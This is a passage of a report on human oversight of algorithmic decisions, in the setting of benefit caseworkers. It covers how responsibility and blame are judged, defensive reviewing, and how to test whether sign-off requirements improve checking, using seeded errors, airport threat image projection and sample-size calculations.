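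Suppose that approvals and rejections are equally likely. Predicting a decision is then like predicting a coin toss, and *H*(*Z*) is exactly 1. If the caseworker departs from the system 2% of the time, whichever way it recommends, then

*H*(*Z* | *Y*) = −(0.02 × log₂ 0.02) − (0.98 × log₂ 0.98) = 0.14.

She contributes about 14%. If she overrides the system 20% of the time, the same calculation gives 72%. The shares are much higher than the override rates because someone who sees only the recommendations cannot tell which ones she will change.

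The formula contains nothing about whether she is right to change them. In the following examples, the system is right in 95% of cases and makes both kinds of mistake equally often:

| Caseworker | Departs from the system | Measured contribution | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves whatever the system recommends | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Corrects every error and changes nothing else | 5% | 29% | 100% |
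| Overrides 5% of cases at random | 5% | 29% | 90.5% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 100% | 50% |

The measure gives the same score to a perfect reviewer and to one who overrides at random, and a higher score to one who decides by coin toss. A caseworker who reversed every recommendation would score 0, because her decisions would be perfectly predictable. An office that used the measure as a target could therefore make its decisions worse.

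A low score doesn't show whether blame is fair, either. A caseworker who can't open the pay slips may score close to 0 because she has no basis for disagreeing, but one who could open them and never does may get the same score and deserves more blame.

Douer and Meyer intend the measure for comparing designs, and their main example is autonomous weapons. It averages over many decisions under stable conditions, so it cannot show how to divide the blame for a particular case. It is more useful as a warning that a description is misleading, as when an office tells the public that its caseworkers make the decisions but their measured contribution is 2%.

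### How outsiders judge the person in charge

People who assign blame usually see a decision from outside, after it has gone wrong. *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2022) tested whether this changes their judgement. In each pair of participants, one made decisions with help from an automated system while the other watched. The study compared two systems with different capabilities.

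Users and observers largely agreed about how capable the system was and how responsible the user was. But observers gave too little weight to the system's capabilities when judging the user's responsibility, and Douer and Meyer warn that managers may therefore blame employees who were right to trust a good system. The caseworker's own account would not be neutral either, because users tended to attribute bad outcomes to the system more than to their own limitations.

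*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) reports an earlier experiment in which participants rated how responsible another person would be in their situation. These ratings were similar to the ones they gave themselves, and were lower when the system was more accurate. Having done the task may have helped participants judge responsibility fairly. If so, an auditor should work through some files with the system before questioning the caseworker about hers.

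Jurors are outsiders too. Michael Bernstein, whose radiologists gave slightly more false alarms when the AI's verdicts stayed on file, led an experiment on how the public would judge such doctors. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the results, which appeared in the journal NEJM AI. More than 1,300 people acted as jurors in invented lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed either bleeding in a patient's brain or an abnormality in the chest. The facts about the AI varied. In the brain case, the results were:

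| What the jurors read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleeding | 50% |
| The AI found the bleeding | Nearly 75% |
| The AI also missed it, and jurors learned how often its negative results are wrong | 33% |

Disagreeing with an AI that turned out to be right clearly made the radiologist look worse. Agreeing with a mistaken AI protected the radiologist much less, if at all. Each of the five groups had fewer than 300 people, so the difference between 56% and 50% could be due to chance.

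The jurors may have been fair, since a radiologist who dismisses a correct warning has had an opportunity that a colleague without AI never had. But the value of a warning depends on how often such warnings are false, which most of the jurors didn't know. They also saw only a case in which the radiologist was wrong, because doctors aren't sued for correctly ignoring false alarms.

In a follow-up with 282 people, the AI always found the bleeding and the radiologist always missed it. When she read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, nearly 75% of jurors thought she had failed in her duty of care. That fell to 53% when she had also read it beforehand without the AI, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. Bernstein told AJMC (2026), a health-care publication, that reading scans twice takes longer but should reduce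 legal liability.

The second reading made the radiologist look more careful, although she missed the bleeding both times. In other experiments, deciding before seeing the AI's answer had no clear benefit once people had to respond to that answer. A hospital could therefore adopt double reading to protect its doctors in court without making patients safer.

In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) found a similar preference for agreement outside the jury system. They asked American and German adults, and German physicians, about a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI's advice on a chemotherapy dose. The patient was harmed in every version. When the AI recommended the standard dose, all three groups thought it more reasonable to accept the advice than to reject it. When the AI recommended an unusual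 dose, they thought accepting and rejecting the advice were about equally reasonable.

Agreement with the AI still matters when its advice is unusual. A doctor who rejects the standard dose departs from both the AI and normal practice, while one who rejects an unusual dose departs only from the AI. Among the Americans, following the AI added about 0.4 points on a 7-point scale when doctors gave the same dose, and giving the standard dose added about 0.3. With unusual advice, the two effects nearly cancel out.

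All of these participants read short descriptions on their own. Real jurors hear lawyers and expert witnesses and then argue with one another, which could make the effects larger or smaller.

### Defensive reviewing

If people expect this kind of judgement, they have reasons to protect themselves at the expense of those they are supposed to protect.

A caseworker can most easily protect herself from blame by agreeing with the system even when she doubts it, because the file then contains no record of her ignoring a warning.

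She can also order extra checks. Grayson Baird, who worked on the juror experiments, told Penn State that patients bear part of the heavy burden of disagreeing with AI, because they go through the anxiety and discomfort of needless tests. Suppose the caseworker's system flags 100 claims as possible fraud, and she concludes from the files that 99 are honest but can't be certain which ones. If she clears all 100, she may have to answer for the one she got wrong. If she sends all 100 to the investigators, she looks cautious, but 99 honest families wait weeks for their money.

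Judges may do something similar. Green cites evidence from several parts of the United States that judges often override an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial. A judge who releases someone who then commits a crime may face public criticism, while nobody can prove that a detained defendant would have behaved well. This gives judges an incentive to detain, but the studies Green cites do not establish that it is why they override the recommendations.

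The opposite defence is to override recommendations just to appear independent. Some regulators treat constant agreement as a sign of rubber-stamping, so a manager might expect each caseworker to change 5% of recommendations. If the system is right in 98% of 1,000 cases, only 20 recommendations need changing. A caseworker who found all 20 would still have to overturn 30 correct ones to reach her target of 50. Accuracy would fall from 98% to 97%, and it would fall further if she missed any of the errors.

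People may interfere too much even without a target. Douer and Meyer suggest that users who correctly feel they add little to a very capable system may intervene more than necessary and make its results worse.

An office can weaken all of these incentives by reviewing agreements, overrides and referrals in the same way, and by counting a needless delay that causes harm as an error.

### Feeling less responsible while remaining liable

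The people blamed may also feel less responsible than they would without the software. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, argues that a computer interface can act as a "moral buffer" that lets people distance themselves from their actions. The user sees symbols instead of the people affected, and can come to feel that the machine is in charge.

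Cummings writes mainly about weapons. In Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. The operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's choice, and they had confusing displays and too little training. Cummings also draws on Stanley Milgram's experiments in the 1960s, in which an authority figure told people to give someone what they believed were electric shocks. About 70% refused when the victim was nearby, but only 35% refused when the victim was out of sight.

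This is an argument by analogy. Milgram's participants had no computer recommending the shocks, and a caseworker who never meets the families was already distant from them when her files were on paper. But Cummings explains how a caseworker can be fully exposed to blame for what she signs while the screen weakens the sense of responsibility that was supposed to make her check it.

Cummings suggests involving as few people as possible in each decision, so that they can't leave the work to one another. An office could also change the caseworker's screen from "Case 4471: reject" to "This ends food assistance for two adults and a baby on 1 June." That might make her look again at a rejection, but it might also make her reluctant to reject even families who don't qualify, so the office should test it first.

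### When blaming the signer is fair

It is fair to blame a signer for an error that she had a real opportunity to catch and did not make a reasonable effort to find. If she lacked the time, evidence, skill or authority, most of the blame belongs to whoever could have supplied them. The same wrong decision can therefore call for different responses:

| What happened | Who should answer for it |
|---|---|
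| The system counted a pay slip twice. The caseworker had time to compare the slips, signed that she had done so, and never opened them | The caseworker, and the office for the system's fault |
| The same, but she had 120 files that day and no way to mark any as unchecked | The manager who set the workload |
| A software update introduced an error that no single file could reveal | The office that should have monitored the system, and the supplier |
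| She read everything, overruled the system for good reasons and was wrong | The office corrects the decision, but she has done nothing blameworthy |
| She doubted a rejection but signed it because disagreeing looked risky | The caseworker, and any manager who penalised overrides |

The second row is the hardest case because she still signed a false statement. That would be her fault only if she could have ticked "not checked" on the form without being punished.

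An investigator can partly test whether the signer could have caught the error. He could give the same file to ten of her colleagues, mixed in with other files, with the usual time limit and without telling them how the case turned out. If eight of them find the double-counted pay slip, she probably should have found it too. If only one does, disciplining her will not prevent the next mistake. He should also learn the system's error rates before he judges her, because that information made jurors more lenient.

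The office should restore the family's benefits before it decides who was to blame, because the family lost the same amount of money whether the caseworker was careless or the software gave her misleading information.

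## Testing whether a sign-off changes behaviour

To find out whether signing makes people more careful, an office has to compare people who sign with people who don't. Giving a disputed file to ten colleagues can show whether the signer should have caught the error, but it doesn't test the effect of signing, because all ten work under the same rule.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares checklists with experiments. A checklist can cheaply confirm that a reviewer has had training and can stop the system, but not that she finds errors. An experiment can test whether she does, but it needs specialists, and its results may not apply to another office or after a software update. The paper suggests adding an experiment when a checklist leaves the answer unclear. The caseworker's office should therefore first check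 whether she has time to review her files, and pay for an experiment only if she does.

A sign-off can fail at any of the four links between the requirement and better decisions, so each link needs its own measure:

| Link | Measure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The requirement raises felt responsibility | A short questionnaire | Whether she checks |
| Felt responsibility raises verification | Time spent, pages opened and outside sources consulted | Whether she understood what she read |
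| Verification catches errors | The share of seeded errors caught | How many correct recommendations she overturns |
| Catching errors improves decisions | The accuracy of a random sample of finished decisions, which someone else decides again from the documents | Why a decision was wrong |

### Measuring felt responsibility

The simplest method is to ask. Each question should make only one claim, unlike the one in Kupfer and colleagues' experiment, which combined three. Caseworkers could rate how far they agree with statements such as these:

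- "The decision in this case was mine."
- "I expect to have to explain this decision to someone."
- "If this decision is wrong, I am partly to blame."

These items are examples and have not been tested as a scale. Every group should get the same items, and no item should repeat the wording of the signed statement. *Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis* notes that direct questions about responsibility may lead people to answer as they think the researcher expects. Anonymous answers that identify only the team would give the caseworker less reason to please her manager.

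Psychologists also use an indirect measure called intentional binding, the perceived shortening of the time between an act and its effect. Many researchers treat it as a sign of the sense of agency, the experience of having caused something. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* describes a procedure in which a participant watches a clock hand that goes round once every 2.56 seconds. In some trials, she presses a key when she likes and reports where the hand was at that moment. In others, she only hears a tone and reports its time. In the rest, her key press causes a tone, and she reports the time of either the press or the tone. The tone usually follows the press by about a quarter of a second, according to *Decoding time from space*.

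People tend to perceive the press as later, and the tone as earlier, when the press causes the tone. If the press seems 20 milliseconds later than it did alone and the tone seems 50 milliseconds earlier, the binding is 70 milliseconds, and a gap of 250 milliseconds seems to last 180.

Researchers disagree about whether binding depends on acting deliberately. *Beyond the "urge to move"* reports that binding does not occur when another person or a magnetic pulse to the brain moves the participant's finger, which suggests that it does. But *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* argues that those experiments had flaws and that newer ones found similar binding without any intended action. People may simply perceive a cause and its effect as closer together.

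Binding also agrees poorly with what people report. *Temporal binding and sense of agency in major depression* found no significant correlation between binding and questionnaire scores in patients or in the comparison group. *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting*, a virtual-reality experiment, found a significant relationship between the two in only one of six conditions.

Even if its defenders are right, the measure is of little use in an office, because it requires an effect within a fraction of a second of the action. When a caseworker signs off on ending a family's benefits, the family loses them days or weeks later. The caseworker can also be certain that she pressed "approve" and still regard the decision as the computer's.

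### Measuring verification

The software can record how long a file was open, which pages the caseworker viewed, and whether she consulted anything outside the file, such as a wage database. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how well such records indicate real checking. They had 36 people complete six programming tasks with an AI agent. In two tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic tests but contained a hidden defect.

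Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects. When they missed one, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, although some of the extra time may have gone into the repair.

Typing and mouse movement were a poor guide to how carefully participants worked. Participants were not typing for 62% of the time on tasks where they resolved the defect, compared with 43% on tasks where they did not, possibly because they were reading or thinking. An office that counts clicks could therefore mistake careful reading for idleness.

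Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were somewhat informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. The 16 people who caught one hidden defect and missed the other rated themselves 0.93 points higher, on average, for the one they caught. An office could use such ratings to see whether a caseworker's checking has changed, but not to rank her against colleagues.

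### Why override rates mislead

Many offices already count overrides, and the ICO's *Human review* guidance tells organisations to log each one with its reasons. The log is useful, but a low override rate is as ambiguous as the high rate of agreement that it implies. Two reviewers with the same rate can differ greatly, because

override rate = *c* × *e* + *f* × (1 − *e*),

where *e* is again the share of recommendations that are wrong, and *c* and *f* are the shares of wrong and right ones that she overturns. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong. One caseworker overturns 30 of those and nothing else. Another overturns 2 of them and 28 correct ones. Both have an override rate of 3%, but the first leaves 20 wrong decisions and the second 76.

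The override rate also depends on how often the software is wrong. If an update reduces the errors from 50 to 10 and the first caseworker still catches 60%, her override rate falls to 0.6%. Her manager might think she has stopped checking. The office has to know which recommendations were wrong to tell whether she has.

### Fake threats in airport baggage

Real bombs are so rare at airports that nobody can judge a screener by how many she finds. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which the X-ray machine adds a stored image of a weapon to the scans of between 1% and 4% of passengers' bags. When the screener reports a threat, the machine immediately shows whether it was fake. If it was, the image disappears and she examines the bag again.

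The fakes are also meant to counter the prevalence effect, people's tendency to miss things they rarely see. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people detect a smaller share of targets when 2% of images contain one than when 50% do, partly because they become less willing to report one. A caseworker whose system is nearly always right may similarly become less willing to report an error.

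*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million fake threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. It compared the results with those of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who found more of the fakes also did better in the covert tests. A screener one standard deviation above average on the fakes had about 1.5 times an average screener's odds of passing a covert test, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%.

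Scores on the fakes were higher than in the covert tests, so they overstate how many real threats screeners find. One reason may be that some fakes look unrealistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 fakes, and the screeners judged 34% unrealistic. For example, a gun might lie on top of a small purse, an unlikely place for a terrorist to hide it. In a later experiment, *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), the same researchers found that badly aligned fakes were easier to spot. But they estimated that removing this flaw would raise the airport's miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

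This evidence supports using fakes to compare people. It is less clear whether fakes make people better at the job, since every screener in the four-year study saw them. Chen and Howe tested this in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016), using simulated tumours and mostly undergraduate participants. They added fakes and told participants about them, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%, and compared this with having two people read each image. With the fakes, participants found more tumours but also raised almost three times as many false alarms. The fakes had made them more willing to report a tumour but had not improved their ability to recognise one.

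Chen and Howe also describe earlier experiments that used short bursts of frequent targets with feedback. Two of these, with baggage screeners and with specialists who examine cells for cancer, did improve people's ability to tell targets from harmless images. An office that plants errors should therefore check whether reviewers become more suspicious overall, as well as whether they catch more errors.

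### Planting errors safely in an office

*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for checking AI judgement in science against known answers, describes human oversight as steps that an office could adapt. The steps are to establish the right answer independently, keep a verified copy, and introduce one known change. For example, two experienced caseworkers could separately work out the benefit in a closed file. The office would then copy the file, change the names, and attach a recommendation that counts one pay slip twice. Because the recommendation contains only one planted error, the office would know which fault a caseworker had missed if they signed it off.

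Some copies should have a correct recommendation. They show how often she overturns a right answer, which seeded errors alone cannot reveal.

Putting a false recommendation in a copied file is safer than putting it in a live one, because no family is waiting for the result. The payment and letter systems should still reject every seeded case number, in case someone forgets to withdraw a file. If the office does alter a live recommendation, it should hold the decision, restore the original recommendation after the reviewer responds, and have her review the case again, as baggage screeners do with real bags.

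Caseworkers should know that some files are seeded as tests and what the office will do with the results, but not which files are seeded. The EU's aviation security rules, as published by the Government of Gibraltar, take this approach. The screening machine gives no warning before it shows a fake threat, but it displays a message afterwards, even if the screener missed it. Managers must also give screeners their individual results every six months. The ICO suggests "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information to test whether reviewers' input is meaningful. Staff who discovered such a test without having been told that testing occurs might reasonably see it as a trap.

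The aviation rules forbid placing fake threats in a fixed position, and aim to prevent a screener from seeing the same complete fake bag twice within 12 months. An office that plants faults in its files should likewise vary the type of fault, its place in the file and its difficulty, and should include omissions such as an unflagged letter about a new baby. Practice at finding one kind of fault may not help with another. In an experiment that Chen and Howe describe, a water bottle that appeared in 44% of images did not help people find a gun that appeared in 1%.

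Buser and colleagues warn that screeners may assume a bag is safe after seeing a message that it contains no fake. A caseworker who reports an error and reads "this was not a test" could make the same mistake, so the message should include a reminder that the file still needs a decision.

### How many seeds the office needs

If caseworkers catch 24 of 60 seeded errors, or 40%, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 29% to 53%. The office therefore cannot tell whether they usually catch fewer than a third of errors or more than half.

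Comparing two groups takes more seeds. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from *p*₁ to *p*₂, each group needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% risk of a false positive, and the 0.84 corresponds to the 80% chance of detection. For a rise from 40% to 55%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.2475) / 0.0225, or about 170 seeds per group.

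Judging individuals is harder still. At the airport, each screener had to see about 100 fakes before 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 80% if the score has consequences for someone, and reaching that level took 214 fakes on average. If 2% of the caseworker's forty files a day are seeds, she will see 100 seeds in about 125 working days. Caseworkers may differ from one another more or less than screeners do, so they may need a different number, but her manager should not discipline her for her results on the first dozen seeds.

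### A trial with three groups

The office could compare three versions of the requirement:

1. **No signature.** Caseworkers review each file and choose "approve" or "reject", but sign nothing.
2. **A bare signature.** They also sign "I have reviewed this recommendation".
3. **Evidence and audit.** They enter the dates and total of the pay slips before they can approve, sign that entry, and know that an auditor will question them about files picked at random.

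Comparing the first two groups shows whether signing has any effect. Comparing the second and third shows whether a better requirement has a larger effect, but can't separate the effect of the form from that of the audit, which raises the chance of being traced. Separating the two would take a fourth group. Everyone should have the same caseload, training and rate of seeding.

The office should assign whole teams at random, because a caseworker who has to type the dates may tell the colleague beside her that the system counts pay slips twice. But members of a team share a manager and habits, so their results are not fully independent. The required number of seeds therefore grows by a factor of

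1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*,

where *m* is the number of seeds per team and *ρ* is the share of the variation in catches that comes from differences between teams. With 30 seeds per team and a *ρ* of 0.05, the factor is 2.45. Each group then needs about 417 seeds and 14 teams. Extra seeds cannot fully replace teams. At that *ρ*, even an unlimited number from one team is worth only 20 independent ones, so each group needs at least nine teams. A smaller office could run the trial jointly with others.

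Catches are only part of the result. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, includes the risks that human intervention introduces among those that oversight should reduce. With invented results for 2,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, the trial could come out like this:

| Group | Errors caught | Correct recommendations overturned | Wrong final decisions | Review time |
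|---|---|---|---|---|
| No signature | 40% | 1% | 79 | 133 hours |
| Bare signature | 42% | 1% | 77 | 133 hours |
| Evidence and audit | 55% | 2% | 83 | 200 hours |

The third group catches the most errors but makes the most wrong decisions, because it overturns 19 more correct recommendations than the others. It also takes 67 more hours. The office might still prefer it if the errors caught were mostly wrongful rejections and the new mistakes were mostly small overpayments.

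A reviewer who does not know which group a file came from should decide again every override and a random sample of agreements. The overrides show how many recommendations were wrongly overturned, and the sample gives an estimate of how many real errors caseworkers missed. If caseworkers catch most planted errors but miss most real ones, the planted errors are too easy. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a similar measure for AI companies, covering the share of AI-generated outputs found to be defective, how serious the defects are and how long they take to surface.

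Langer and colleagues warn that an organisation can, in hindsight, present almost any form of oversight as the best possible. The office should therefore write down, before the trial, how large a gain would justify the extra time and how many wrong overrides it would accept.

### Whether the effect lasts

A new form may make people careful for a few weeks because it is new. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, some participants saw the agent's code visibly fail and then met a hidden defect. They resolved the defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came in the next task, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Chen and Howe also report that the effect of a burst of frequent targets wears off within a few dozen images.

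The office should measure all three groups in the first month and again after three, six and twelve months, with new seeds each time. At the airport, scores rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues could not tell whether screeners had improved or come to recognise the stored images. The office should also keep the group without a signature for the whole year, because if every group catches fewer errors by December, the cause may be a heavier workload rather than a decline in the signature's effect.

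To find out whether a gain of 15 percentage points has halved, the office would need about eight times as many seeds as it needed to detect the original gain, or 1,360 per group at each measurement, before allowing for teams. Most offices could therefore detect only a large drop.

After six months, the office could also stop the audits in half of the third group's teams, chosen at random. If their catches fall while the others' stay the same, the audits are still having an effect. If neither changes, the office can probably run fewer audits.

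### When to drop or change the sign-off

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| People report more responsibility but check no more | Replace the general statement with a specific check |
| They open more documents but catch no more errors | Train them on the errors they miss, or give them better evidence |
| They catch more errors, but final decisions are no more accurate | Get a second opinion on overrides, or drop the requirement |
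| A bare signature does no better than none | Stop counting it as a safeguard, and keep it only if the record is useful |
| The gain disappears within months | Change the audit, and drop the requirement if that fails |
| The gain costs more time than the office can supply | Limit the requirement to decisions that do serious harm if wrong |

A difference that isn't statistically significant does not show that a signature has no effect. Suppose each group reviews 170 independent seeds, and the unsigned group catches 40% while the signed group catches 42%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 8 points worse to 12 points better, so the office could rule out a gain of 15 points but not one of 10. If a gain of 10 points would be worth having, the office should collect more data before it drops the signature.
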